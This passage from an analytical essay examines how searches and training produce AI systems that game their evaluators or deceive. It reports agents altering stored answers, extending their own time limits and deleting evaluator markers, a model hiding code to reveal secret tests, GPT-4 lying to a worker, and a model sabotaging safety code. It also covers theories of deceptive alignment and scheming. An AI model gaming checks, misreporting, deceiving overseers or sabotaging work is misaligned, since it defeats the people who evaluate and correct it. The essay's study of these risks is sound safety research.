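The case most like the van planner comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites short programs and an evaluator scores them. FunSearch made an advance on a long-standing mathematical problem, but Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that it also found many ways to fool the evaluator. Some programs returned complex numbers where the evaluator expected ordinary ones, and others changed their inputs. In one case, the evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer, and FunSearch found that answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

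This was a very small breakout. The program was supposed to return a value, but it changed something that belonged to the evaluator. The change raised its score, so the breakout came about through selection. But a random mutation would hardly ever have produced that code. The language model that wrote it had learned how programs store things in memory, and nobody has established whether it "meant" to cheat in any useful sense. The finished program was short and had no model of its situation, so it was not itself acting strategically.

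In other accounts in the collection, the score also rewarded unintended behaviour, and the search found it.

| What the search trained | What it scored | What the researchers assumed | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A player for a boat-racing game | Points in the game | High scorers finish the race | A boat circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, for 20% more points than human players |
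| A robot claw | People's judgement of video clips | A claw that seems to hold an object is holding it | A claw between the camera and the object |
| Teams playing hide-and-seek | Staying hidden, or finding the hiders | Objects stay in the play area | Hiders pushing ramps out through the wall |
| A player for the game Doom | Success in a neural network's imitation of the game | The imitation behaves like the game | Movements that stopped the monsters from firing |
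| A network turning aerial photos into maps | How well it could recover the photo from the map | The map contains only what a map shows | A copy of the photo hidden in faint patterns on the map |
| A player for Pokémon | Unfamiliar screens | New screens mean new places | A player watching animated flowers and water |
| A generator of programming puzzles | The variety of skills needed, according to a language model | The judge reads the code | Simple puzzles with comments claiming they needed advanced skills |
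| A text generator | Positive sentiment, according to another network | Stories can be cheerful in many ways | Every story turning into a wedding party |

Dharna and colleagues conclude from these cases that a system will reach outside its sandbox if doing so can achieve its goal, but one of their own cases suggests this isn't always true. OpenAI researchers trained networks to play Minecraft by imitating videos of human players, then rewarded them for making tools. A glitch let a network earn the reward by displaying a tool in its inventory without making one. A network that had imitated all kinds of play exploited the glitch and never learned to make even a simple pickaxe. A second network, which had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games, did not have this problem.

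People spend those first minutes making basic tools, so the second network was much more likely to make a real tool, and real tools led to larger rewards. Both networks could use the glitch, but they differed in how common intended solutions were in the base distribution and how much reward those solutions earned.

### Searches that write AI code

The AI Scientist, built by researchers at the company Sakana AI and two universities, uses language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and report the results. Its developers limited each experiment to two hours. When one experiment reached the limit, the system changed the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script launch itself repeatedly until it crashed. Neither episode involved a search choosing among rival candidates by score.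 Changing the time limit was a simple case of strategy because it was a means to an end, but the self-launching script is harder to classify.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to fix software. An agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests the result on a set of programming problems. The system adds working versions to an archive, from which it picks the next agents to modify. The language model itself stays fixed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in one benchmark, up from 20% for the original. It also outperformed the original on a benchmark that wasn't used to select it, and with other language models, so most of the gain was probably real.

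In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the search to look for agents that faked tool use less often. The language model sometimes reported running a tool, such as a set of tests, when it had only written out what the result might look like. The evaluator put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool's output, and the agent lost points. Over 150 rounds, the best agent that didn't exploit the evaluator scored 1.67 out of 2. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, by removing the code that wrote the markers. The model could still invent results, but the evaluator could no longer detect them.

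Zhang and colleagues told the agents not to change the markers, but nothing enforced this rule. They also hid the checking functions from the agents, and found that this made exploits less frequent but did not prevent them. They give no figures for the difference.

It isn't clear that the agent was trying to cheat. A comment in the changed code describes the edit as replacing text markers with a "structured format", which is a common kind of tidying in programming. The model may have made the edit for that reason, or it may have worked out that the markers were lowering its score. Either way, the result scored well, which was enough for selection to favour it. Zhang and colleagues could trace what had happened because the archive records every change. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

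In February 2025, Sakana AI claimed that its AI CUDA Engineer had achieved speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The system combined evolution with language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips. It scored kernels on speed, provided they passed a correctness test. Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company then acknowledged that some kernels had bypassed the correctness test by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits the discovery to a Twitter user who had looked through some of the kernels.

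Sakana's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes kernels that pass the checks of KernelBench, a widely used test set, with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter evaluator. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), by other researchers, draws on Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, it takes the fastest supposedly correct kernel, rejects it if it games the test or merely calls PyTorch, and moves on to the next fastest until one passes. It makes sense to check the fastest kernels first, because a search that ranks by speed will put fake speedups at the top.

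Ordinary training can also produce unintended solutions. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, rose 20% over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. The engineers suspected an exploit because no other benchmark showed the jump, and they found one.

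A search can also make exploits rarer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search called AIDE² over agents that improve code. Agents could see one set of scores while they worked on a task, but the search chose among them using a second set, from data they never saw. Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The researchers then tested the agents on writing kernels, a kind of task not used in the selection, and measured how often they raised the visible score without real improvement. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% by the end of the run, compared with 39% for the company's hand-built agent.

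Nothing in the search penalised exploits directly. But an agent that fooled the visible score gained nothing on the hidden one and wasted part of its budget, so selection plausibly worked against exploits. The result comes from a single main run at Weco AI, the company that develops the agents, and 32% is still high. It does show that selection pressure need not increase exploits if the score used for selection is hard to fool.

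### How common are exploits?

The collected stories don't show how often searches find unintended solutions, because they don't include a count of all the searches run. For each evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio, there may have been ten or ten thousand that did what their designers wanted, and nobody reports those to a collection of surprises. Some unintended solutions also go unreported, because researchers fix dull exploits quickly without mentioning them and can't report the ones they fail to notice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* says that such stories rarely fit the standard scientific narrative and tend to be shared only among practitioners. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest.

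Recent studies have begun to measure reward hacking, usually by comparing a score available to the program with one hidden from it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. For a database, the visible tests check each command separately, and the hidden tests combine commands in one query. The specification requires commands to work both ways. *SpecBench* defines the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

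Nearly every system passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between its scores on visible and hidden tests was often wide. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under three search methods. The largest gap on any task with a reference solution under 10,000 lines was 21 points, while some gaps on tasks over 25,000 lines reached 100, meaning that the program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More searching did not close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps widened.

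The earlier pass-mark calculation predicts roughly this, because programs that solve the task as intended become rarer as the task grows, while the number of visible tests stays at about 60.

Not all of this should be called "reward hacking", though. One system produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. But a database whose commands work separately and fail together may just be badly built. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work, and only part of it comes from exploits. Weaker models had larger gaps, which incompetence explains at least as well as exploits do.

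Other studies look for exploits more directly. *EvilGenie* (2025) observed explicit reward hacking by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by both and Google's Gemini CLI. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares visible and hidden tasks across thousands of attempts by three leading models to speed up kernels and algorithms. It calls reward hacking a central failure mode of such systems. NIST, the US standards agency, says developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

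Exploits can be common enough to make a measurement nearly meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

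| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these three figures robust. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same behaviour. METR says only that it detected cheating at a higher rate in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and that the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect the rate. The cheating looks like strategy, since the model worked out how the tests operated and used that knowledge within a single task. Selection during training may have given the model the habit of cheating, but METR's tests could not show this.

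All these rates describe finished agents or finished pieces of work, where selection can make exploits far more or less common than they are among single proposals. The figures of 32% and 55% therefore apply only to the agents, tasks and evaluators tested, but they do show that exploits are sometimes an ordinary outcome of a search.

### Did anything break out by chance?

The 26 accounts in *AI Finds A Way* can be sorted by the three routes. In 19, an unintended solution raised the score, so the search favoured it. One of these solutions was welcome. A program for designing quantum-optics experiments found a state with ten dimensions of entanglement, when its creator had thought the limit was nine. Four more accounts describe systems that found new strategies in games without exploiting a faulty score. The last three describe single episodes involving language models, with no pool of candidates.

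In one of those three, Claude 3 Opus remarked that a sentence about pizza toppings, planted among unrelated documents, might be a test. In another, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. GPT-4 was acting strategically, but it had a lot of help, since researchers had suggested hiring the worker and did the typing. The third is the AI Scientist.

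A few of these classifications are debatable, and 19 out of 26 is not a frequency, given how the accounts were chosen. But selection is clearly the usual route among the cases people have noticed. It also accounts for the clearest breakout, FunSearch's altered answer, and probably for the memory exploit in the AI CUDA Engineer. Neither is known to have reached beyond its own evaluator. (The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents reached real outside systems need separate treatment.)

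Of these cases, the AI Scientist's self-launching script is the best candidate for one that arose by chance. It crashed, so it can't have helped the experiment, and no search had favoured it. But the system's developers took it for an attempt to gain more running time, which would make it a failed strategy. They ran the system in a sandbox and mention no effect outside it, so even if the script arose by chance, it doesn't seem to have been a breakout.

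That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because people found these exploits by investigating suspiciously good scores. Bird and Layzell examined their circuit because it scored almost perfectly but looked wrong on the oscilloscope. Poolside's engineers noticed a jump on one benchmark that didn't appear on any other, and outsiders examined Sakana's kernels after the company announced extraordinary speeds. A chance breakout, like the van planner's stray instruction, doesn't change the score, so nobody has a reason to inspect the code.

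To catch such a breakout, researchers would have to record and review everything that every candidate touches, including the thousands of candidates they discard. None of these studies reports doing that. If researchers did this and found no stray effects in 30,000 candidates, they could estimate that the rate for that search is below about one in 10,000, which would be useful for similar searches.

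## Would a search find designs that deceive on purpose?

A log of everything the candidates touch would expose a stray instruction, but it might miss a program that knows about the log and behaves well while being monitored. Many people who worry about AI, including some who find blind accidents implausible, think such programs are the main danger. To produce one, a search with no goals of its own would have to create a program that has goals and hides them well enough to pass inspection.

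### A search that finds a searcher

The standard account of how this could happen comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without doing any such search, so it is not an optimiser, although the person who designed it was. Training is also an optimiser, and the network it produces may sometimes be one too. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for "below"), though a plainer name is a learned optimiser.

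A van route planner is an optimiser if it tries out many routes and keeps the shortest, but not if it just stores one fixed route for each town. The first kind counts even though it searches only over routes and compares them only by length.

Hubinger and colleagues give a small model of when a search would favour learned optimisers. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the outer search has P bits of selection pressure to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building an internal search that contributes x bits in whatever situation comes up. It has to divide the rest among the N situations. The best x is the one that maximises

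(P − f(x)) / N + x

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify f. Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x), the number of bits needed to build an internal search that supplies x bits, is x². With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, so internal search supplies only 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 kinds, it supplies 50 of 125. With 200, the whole budget goes into building the internal search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it seems right that internal search becomes more useful as situations become more varied. A few fixed rules are enough to play noughts and crosses, but a program acting in the real world will keep meeting situations that nobody prepared it for.

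The outer search also has to be able to move in small steps to a design that contains an optimiser, and much of the optimiser may have to be in place before any of it raises the score. Hubinger and colleagues were sure that the systems of 2019 did not contain dangerous learned optimisers, but did not know whether later ones would.

### How a wrong goal could lead to good behaviour

Nothing guarantees that a learned optimiser's goal matches the score, because the outer search scores only the program's behaviour. Suppose a program learns to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door in training happens to be red. A program that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will score the same. Wrong goals can have an advantage, because they may take less computation to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its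 genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can decide much more quickly to avoid the injury.

A program that was meant to find doors but looks for red things instead is not deceptive. It behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, and its makers will discover the mistake the first time they test it on a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues give three further conditions for what they call deceptive alignment. The program's goal must extend beyond the current round of training, so that changing the program could affect whether the goal is met. The program must have some model of what training is selecting for. It must also predict that the threat of being changed will end at some point.

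Their example is a robot on a small grid. The score rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five runs. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, training will replace its goal with A. The robot knows all this. Going to B during training would get it there only once, while going to A twice and then to B would get it there three times. Going to A during training is therefore the better plan, however long training lasts, as long as at least two runs follow.

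The plan fails if any condition is missing. A robot that cares only about the current run will head straight for B, and training will correct it. The conditions are demanding, but Hubinger and colleagues describe ways in which each could arise. A task that requires planning across runs might produce a goal that spans them. Knowledge of the score could build up gradually, since each piece of it helps the program score better. A program could also get this knowledge from its data. For example, a stock-forecasting program given material about current AI technology could learn about its own situation.

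Once a deceptive program behaves perfectly in training, the score has almost no further effect on its goal, which may then stay as it is. A search could therefore reach such a program in more than one way. The score selects for the ability to work out what the engineers want, but the hidden goal does not raise the score, so chance may largely determine which goal the program ends up with. Its later behavior is strategic and could include a breakout, since exploiting a flaw in its software might end the threat of being changed.

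The robot example assumes a program that already meets all three conditions. It gives no idea how often a search would produce one.

### Reasoners inside simple programs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a search over all possible programs could also find deceptive ones. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expands on his argument. The Solomonoff prior is an idealised way of predicting a sequence of data. It weights every program that could have produced the sequence by its length, halving the weight for each extra bit.

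Some short programs simulate whole universes, because a few simple rules can generate a great deal if they run for long enough. Beings that reason might evolve in one of these universes. They could work out that someone is making predictions by weighing programs like the one they live in, and is acting on the results. They could then make one place in their universe display the data this person is trying to predict. A program that runs the universe's rules and reads off that place would predict correctly until a prediction mattered enough to the beings that they changed the display.

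If the honest explanation of the data takes 1,000 bits and the beings' program takes 980, theirs gets 2^20 (about a million) times as much weight. Such programs would be a tiny fraction of all programs, but they could still make up most of the weight among programs that fit the data. The same was true of exploits among the planners that passed.

The argument is contested. A forum post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior. The beings live inside computer programs, so they can't calculate it either, and it is unclear how they could look for universes where someone uses it. A reply says they don't need to calculate it, only to make the same predictions more efficiently than the outer search does, and that problems often have both slow and fast solutions. Cole Wyeth objected that if a perfect reasoner concludes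 it may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere with it, then perhaps it is right, and nobody has attacked it. He partly withdrew this objection in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025).

Simulated universes pose little risk to the delivery firm. Its computers stop any planner that runs too long, and a program that had to evolve a civilisation before planning a van's round would not finish. A time limit is less likely to exclude a compact reasoner of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe. They expect a penalty on running time to make learned optimisers less likely, but also to make any that do appear match the intended goal less closely, because crude goals are quicker to pursue.

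### Counting goals

The argument that such reasoners would usually be deceivers is itself a counting argument. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many more goals fit the training data than the intended one, so if a program's goal becomes fixed, it will most likely be a wrong one. Joe Carlsmith developed the idea in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), where a "schemer" is an AI that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. An honest AI needs a fairly specific goal to score well, whereas almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well for now. There are therefore "more" schemers than honest AIs that score well and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

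Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He concedes that this is "not especially principled".

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) replied by showing that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Their example is a neural network trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,096,561 ways of assigning answers to all possible pairs agree with every example, and almost all of them are wrong for nearly every other pair. If training were equally likely to pick any of them, the network would memorise its examples and fail on new sums, but real networks do learn to add.

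Bad networks are not hard to find, either. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%, while ordinarily trained networks scored 98.5%. The bad networks often had similar weights to the good ones, but ordinary training still avoided them.

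Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which a triangle with equal sides has its corners on a circle and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means. It is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random within the circle.

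Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems will have the kind of goals that deliberate deception requires. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many operating plans, has a second network estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that if the number of plans were enormous, the system would pick one that happens to fool the second network, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the hospital's administrator. This is a reasonable argument against expecting strategic deception, but the search in their example still selects a plan that exploits the second network's errors.

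They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their arguments do not support a figure that low. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but does not give a reason to rule it out. They briefly offer some reasons to rule it out. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer being tested. This evidence is relevant but too indirect to justify odds of a thousand to one against scheming.

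### The replies to Belrose and Pope

Hubinger replied in the discussion that they had counted the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, and a simple behaviour has more such settings than a complicated one. Suppose a program has 20 bits. A behaviour that needs 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2^15 programs produce it. One that needs 15 leaves 5 free, so 2^5 programs produce it, and the simpler behaviour is 1,024 times as common. Adding takes far fewer bits to specify than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers, so if we count programs, we should expect networks to learn to add.

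This makes counting workable in general, but Carlsmith's argument now needs schemers to be common after weighting by simplicity, and it isn't obvious that they are. One reader of the essay argued that they would be, because specifying that an AI has some goal or other takes fewer bits than specifying that its goal is to be helpful. On this argument, if a program's goal is whatever happens to be in a certain part of its memory, that goal will almost certainly be something nobody wants. Another reader couldn't see what counting still added once simplicity determined the weights.

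The same exchange brought up an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that ruling out every goal simpler than the intended one gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex. A 20-bit goal, for example, has about a million shorter alternatives. But one well-chosen test can eliminate many alternatives at once, and the coin experiment suggests that a few tests may be enough to rule out simple proxies like running to the right.

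This evidence is much less reassuring about deceivers. Moving the coin exposes a program that simply runs to the right, but a program that wants to run to the right and knows it is in training will collect the coin wherever it is. As a defender of the counting argument pointed out, a program with any goal can perform well if it is prepared to scheme for that goal. The defender also granted that the game-playing programs were far too simple to scheme, and that deception takes extra computation because the program has to keep track of both the truth and what it is pretending. How much rarer this extra computation makes deceivers is an open question.

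### Can one accept one count and reject the other?

This inquiry began with an argument that counting designs shows nobody need worry about accidents, and that the real danger is deliberate deception. Carlsmith counts designs to argue that deception is likely. The two counts are compatible because the first covers all possible programs and the second covers only those that do well in training. Deceivers could be a negligible share of the first group and a large share of the second.

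An argument that dismisses breakouts because they are rare among all programs should also dismiss deceivers. A deceiver has to model its situation, pursue a goal and recognise when it is safe to act. Most programs that can do all this must be more complicated than a planner that overwrites a table of distances, so rarity rules them out even more firmly. The usual reply is that training favours the abilities deceivers need, which may well be true. If so, rarity among all programs is no longer the right test for breakouts either, because the score also favours exploits.

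Anyone who rejects Carlsmith's count because training does not sample evenly has to give up the optimistic count for the same reason. *counting arguments in ai safety* compares training to evolution. Of all the strings of DNA that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because evolution works in places where legs are useful. The post is sceptical of both optimists and pessimists who claim to know what future AI systems will want, but it still concludes that counting arguments are weak evidence, and weaker the less they resemble the way people actually train AI, which seems about right.

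One reason to keep the emphasis on deception doesn't rely on either count. The Alignment Research Center compares how dangerous a deceptive engineering assistant and a benign one would each be if it existed, and that comparison can be correct even if searches hardly ever produce the deceptive one.

Improving the score may also increase the share of winners that are deceivers. Suppose the base probability of a passing exploit is 10^-12, that of an honest solution 10^-15, and that of a deceiver 10^-18. With a faulty score, about one winner in a million is a deceiver, and nearly all the others are exploits. If the engineers repair the score so that no exploit passes, honest solutions make up 99.9% of winners and deceivers 0.1%, a thousand times their earlier share. Deceivers are still as rare in the base distribution, but the repair removed the exploits and not the deceivers, because a deceiver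 can pass any test that an honest program can pass, as long as it can tell that it is being tested. Deliberate deception could therefore become the main remaining danger in a well-designed search, even while exploits of a faulty score are still the main danger in most actual searches.

### When deceiving the judges pays

A search may also reward deception directly. Harris models a future in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. This allocation is the system's fitness. In one version of the model, every program has two separate traits, its capability and its way of deceiving human evaluators. Each trait adds to fitness, so that

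fitness = contribution of capability + contribution of deception

Harris proves that under certain conditions, selection drives the contributions of capability and deception to fitness to the highest values the systems can reach. Suppose capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3. If the population's average fitness reaches 12.9, deception must contribute at least 2.9 on average. As the average fitness approaches 13, both average contributions must approach their limits.

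The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which is as fit as the original and makes only copies of itself. Without the second assumption, good designs can disappear, and Harris shows that average fitness may fall to zero. The proof also assumes that deception and capability vary independently, so that a deceptive system is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. This could easily be false. If every unit of fitness gained by deception reduced capability by two units, the fittest program would not deceive at all.

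Deception in Harris's model is whatever makes evaluators rate a program above its real worth, so it need not involve any strategy. Harris explicitly treats the programs as mechanisms without intentions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a narrower definition, under which a system deceives only if its output differs from what it represents internally. The robot claw that hovered between the camera and the object would count as deceptive in Harris's model if human judges rewarded it, but not under Grey and Segerie's definition. Selection can also produce the appearance of honesty without intent, as when self-copying programs evolved to stop copying themselves in a test environment they had no concept of.

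Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. He expects this to remove the advantage of deceiving people but not the advantage of exploiting the test. The agent that deleted its evaluator's markers showed that an automatic evaluator can be easy to fool, so the firm might only exchange one kind of exploit for another. A program that models its situation could also do well on an objective test for its own reasons. Harris's model excludes this possibility because its programs cannot adjust their designs in response to what people do.

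### Experiments on deception

Researchers have since found AI systems that behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, looking for "covert actions" such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting. They then tried it on 26 kinds of test that were unlike its training, with more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

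The model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be undergoing an alignment test. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

This is good evidence of strategy in the narrow sense. The evolved program that used different weights in training and validation had no representation of either, while o3 described the test in words, and the description affected what it did. The results don't show that o3 had a lasting goal of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues' first condition requires. They also don't show how the habit arose. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test scores as highly on those tests as one that always behaves well, so training could have favoured either. METR's June 2026 findings on GPT-5.6 Sol don't show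 how that model came to cheat either.

Anthropic's researchers came closer to observing deception as it developed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned.

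Training selected for the cheating because it raised the score. The sabotage did not raise the score and was selected only indirectly, because it came along with the cheating, much as code for writing files might be more common among planners that pass. An estimate of how rare sabotage is among all possible models, or even among models before this training, would have badly underestimated it. The model also reasoned strategically in private, considering what its questioners wanted to hear and answering accordingly. The researchers supplied the documents and chose vulnerable tasks, so the percentages do not measure how often ordinary training has this result.

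MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the instructions during training to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%, even though the score and the exploit were the same in both versions. This is probably because a model that cheats against instructions learns to act like a system that defies its makers, while a model that has permission to cheat does not. If so, how often a search produces deceivers depends partly on how the candidates interpret the behaviour they are rewarded for, which a count of possible designs leaves out.

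## Can human reviewers catch a bad result?

Even if blind accidents are too improbable to matter, two dangers remain: deliberate deception, and somebody approving a result they should have rejected. The delivery firm's planner can't send out any vans until a manager approves it, and the manager can reject a planner that routes vans the wrong way along one-way streets. If managers reliably rejected bad planners, it would hardly matter how many the search produced.

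Review can only prevent harm that would happen after a candidate is approved, though. If a candidate breaks out while the computer is scoring it, reviewers will read its code too late to stop it. When the harm would come after approval, whether reviewers catch a dangerous candidate depends a lot on why the candidates they see look good.

### Sirens and advertisements

*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (Stuart Armstrong, 2014) describes a search over future worlds. An AI presents designs for the future, people inspect them, and the one they approve becomes real. Armstrong first supposes that the AI is evil, but so tightly constrained that it can only choose which designs to present. It would offer what he calls a siren world, one that seems irresistibly attractive but conceals terrible suffering where the inspectors don't look. The AI would have plenty of room to hide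 the suffering, because a whole future is far more complicated than any criteria people could use to inspect it.

He then drops the evil AI from the argument. Siren worlds are among the possible futures even if nobody designs them, so a search through all possible futures would find some. They may well be rarer than good worlds, since a siren world has to contain both the misery and the machinery for concealing it. But the search would also find "marketing worlds", in which nobody has hidden anything on purpose and anything bad is a by-product. These rank highest because the search selects for appeal to the inspectors, and everything in a marketing world serves that appeal.

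A siren world built by an evil AI is designed to deceive, whereas a marketing world is a product of selection, like the robot claw that only seemed to hold its object. Armstrong thinks extra layers of checking don't remove the problem. If a summary filters the designs, a program checks the survivors and a person glances at the result, the search will favour designs that get past all three.

### How far to search

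In the comments under his post, Armstrong gave an example in which one design in 10^100 is acceptable, one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, and the inspectors choose the top-ranked design. Any siren or marketing world in the pool will outrank the acceptable ones.

| Designs searched | Acceptable designs expected | Siren or marketing worlds expected | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^90 | 10^-10 | 10^-30 | Neither kind |
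| 10^102 | 100 | 10^-18 | An acceptable design |
| 10^110 | 10^10 | 10^-10 | An acceptable design |
| 10^130 | 10^30 | 10^10 | A siren or marketing world |

A search of 10^110 designs has about a one in ten billion chance of finding any bad design. In a search of 10^130, acceptable designs outnumber bad ones by 10^20 to 1, but a bad one still wins because the inspectors look only at the top of the ranking. Armstrong suggested stopping at 10^101 or 10^102.

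The figures are invented, and no computer could examine 10^110 candidates. But the same thing can happen in a search on the depot's scale. If one planner in 100 is good and one in a million is dangerous but looks superb, a pool of 1,024 will contain about ten good planners and has a 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous one. A pool of ten million will contain about ten dangerous planners, and a manager who picks the most impressive planner will pick one of them.

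One commenter objected that the proportion of bad designs is the same however many the search examines. That proportion is the chance that a randomly picked design is bad, but the chance that the highest-ranked design is bad depends on how many are examined. Another commenter, Lumifer, proposed taking the first design that meets the criteria, and Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own idea. If the siren and marketing worlds all meet the criteria too, the chance that the first design to pass is bad is about 10^-20 by the earlier pass-mark formula, however long the search takes.

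Raising the standard can undo this. If the inspectors become so demanding that only one design in 10^125 is both acceptable and good enough to pass, while every siren and marketing world still passes, about 99.999% of the designs that pass will be bad. This follows from the quantilizer's bound, with the share of candidates that a reviewer approves in place of q, though a commenter found it counter-intuitive that a higher standard should make a horrific world more likely. A reviewer who approves half of the candidates can at most double the share of bad ones, whereas one who approves one in a million could multiply it by a million.

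The safe range also depends on bad designs being rarer than good ones. Another commenter pointed out that a future run by an AI whose makers botched its values might look as attractive as a good future, and that botched AIs are probably more common than sound ones. If both are true, stopping the search early would not help.

Armstrong also suggested searching only realistic futures, such as those that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions. That gives about 33.6 million futures (2^25), too few to contain a marketing world by luck. He added the crucial condition that none of the decisions should lead to an AI that tries to pass the inspection. In a commenter's example of how one might, the inspectors are deciding whether to buy shares in a small company that will, years later, build an AI with a harmful goal. The AI works out that its existence depends on what people see when they preview the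 future, so it covers the world with billboards that argue persuasively for building it. An inspector reads one and is convinced. Searching fewer futures does little to protect against such an AI if it is already in one of them, because it sets out to persuade the inspectors.

### Does looking good crowd out being good?

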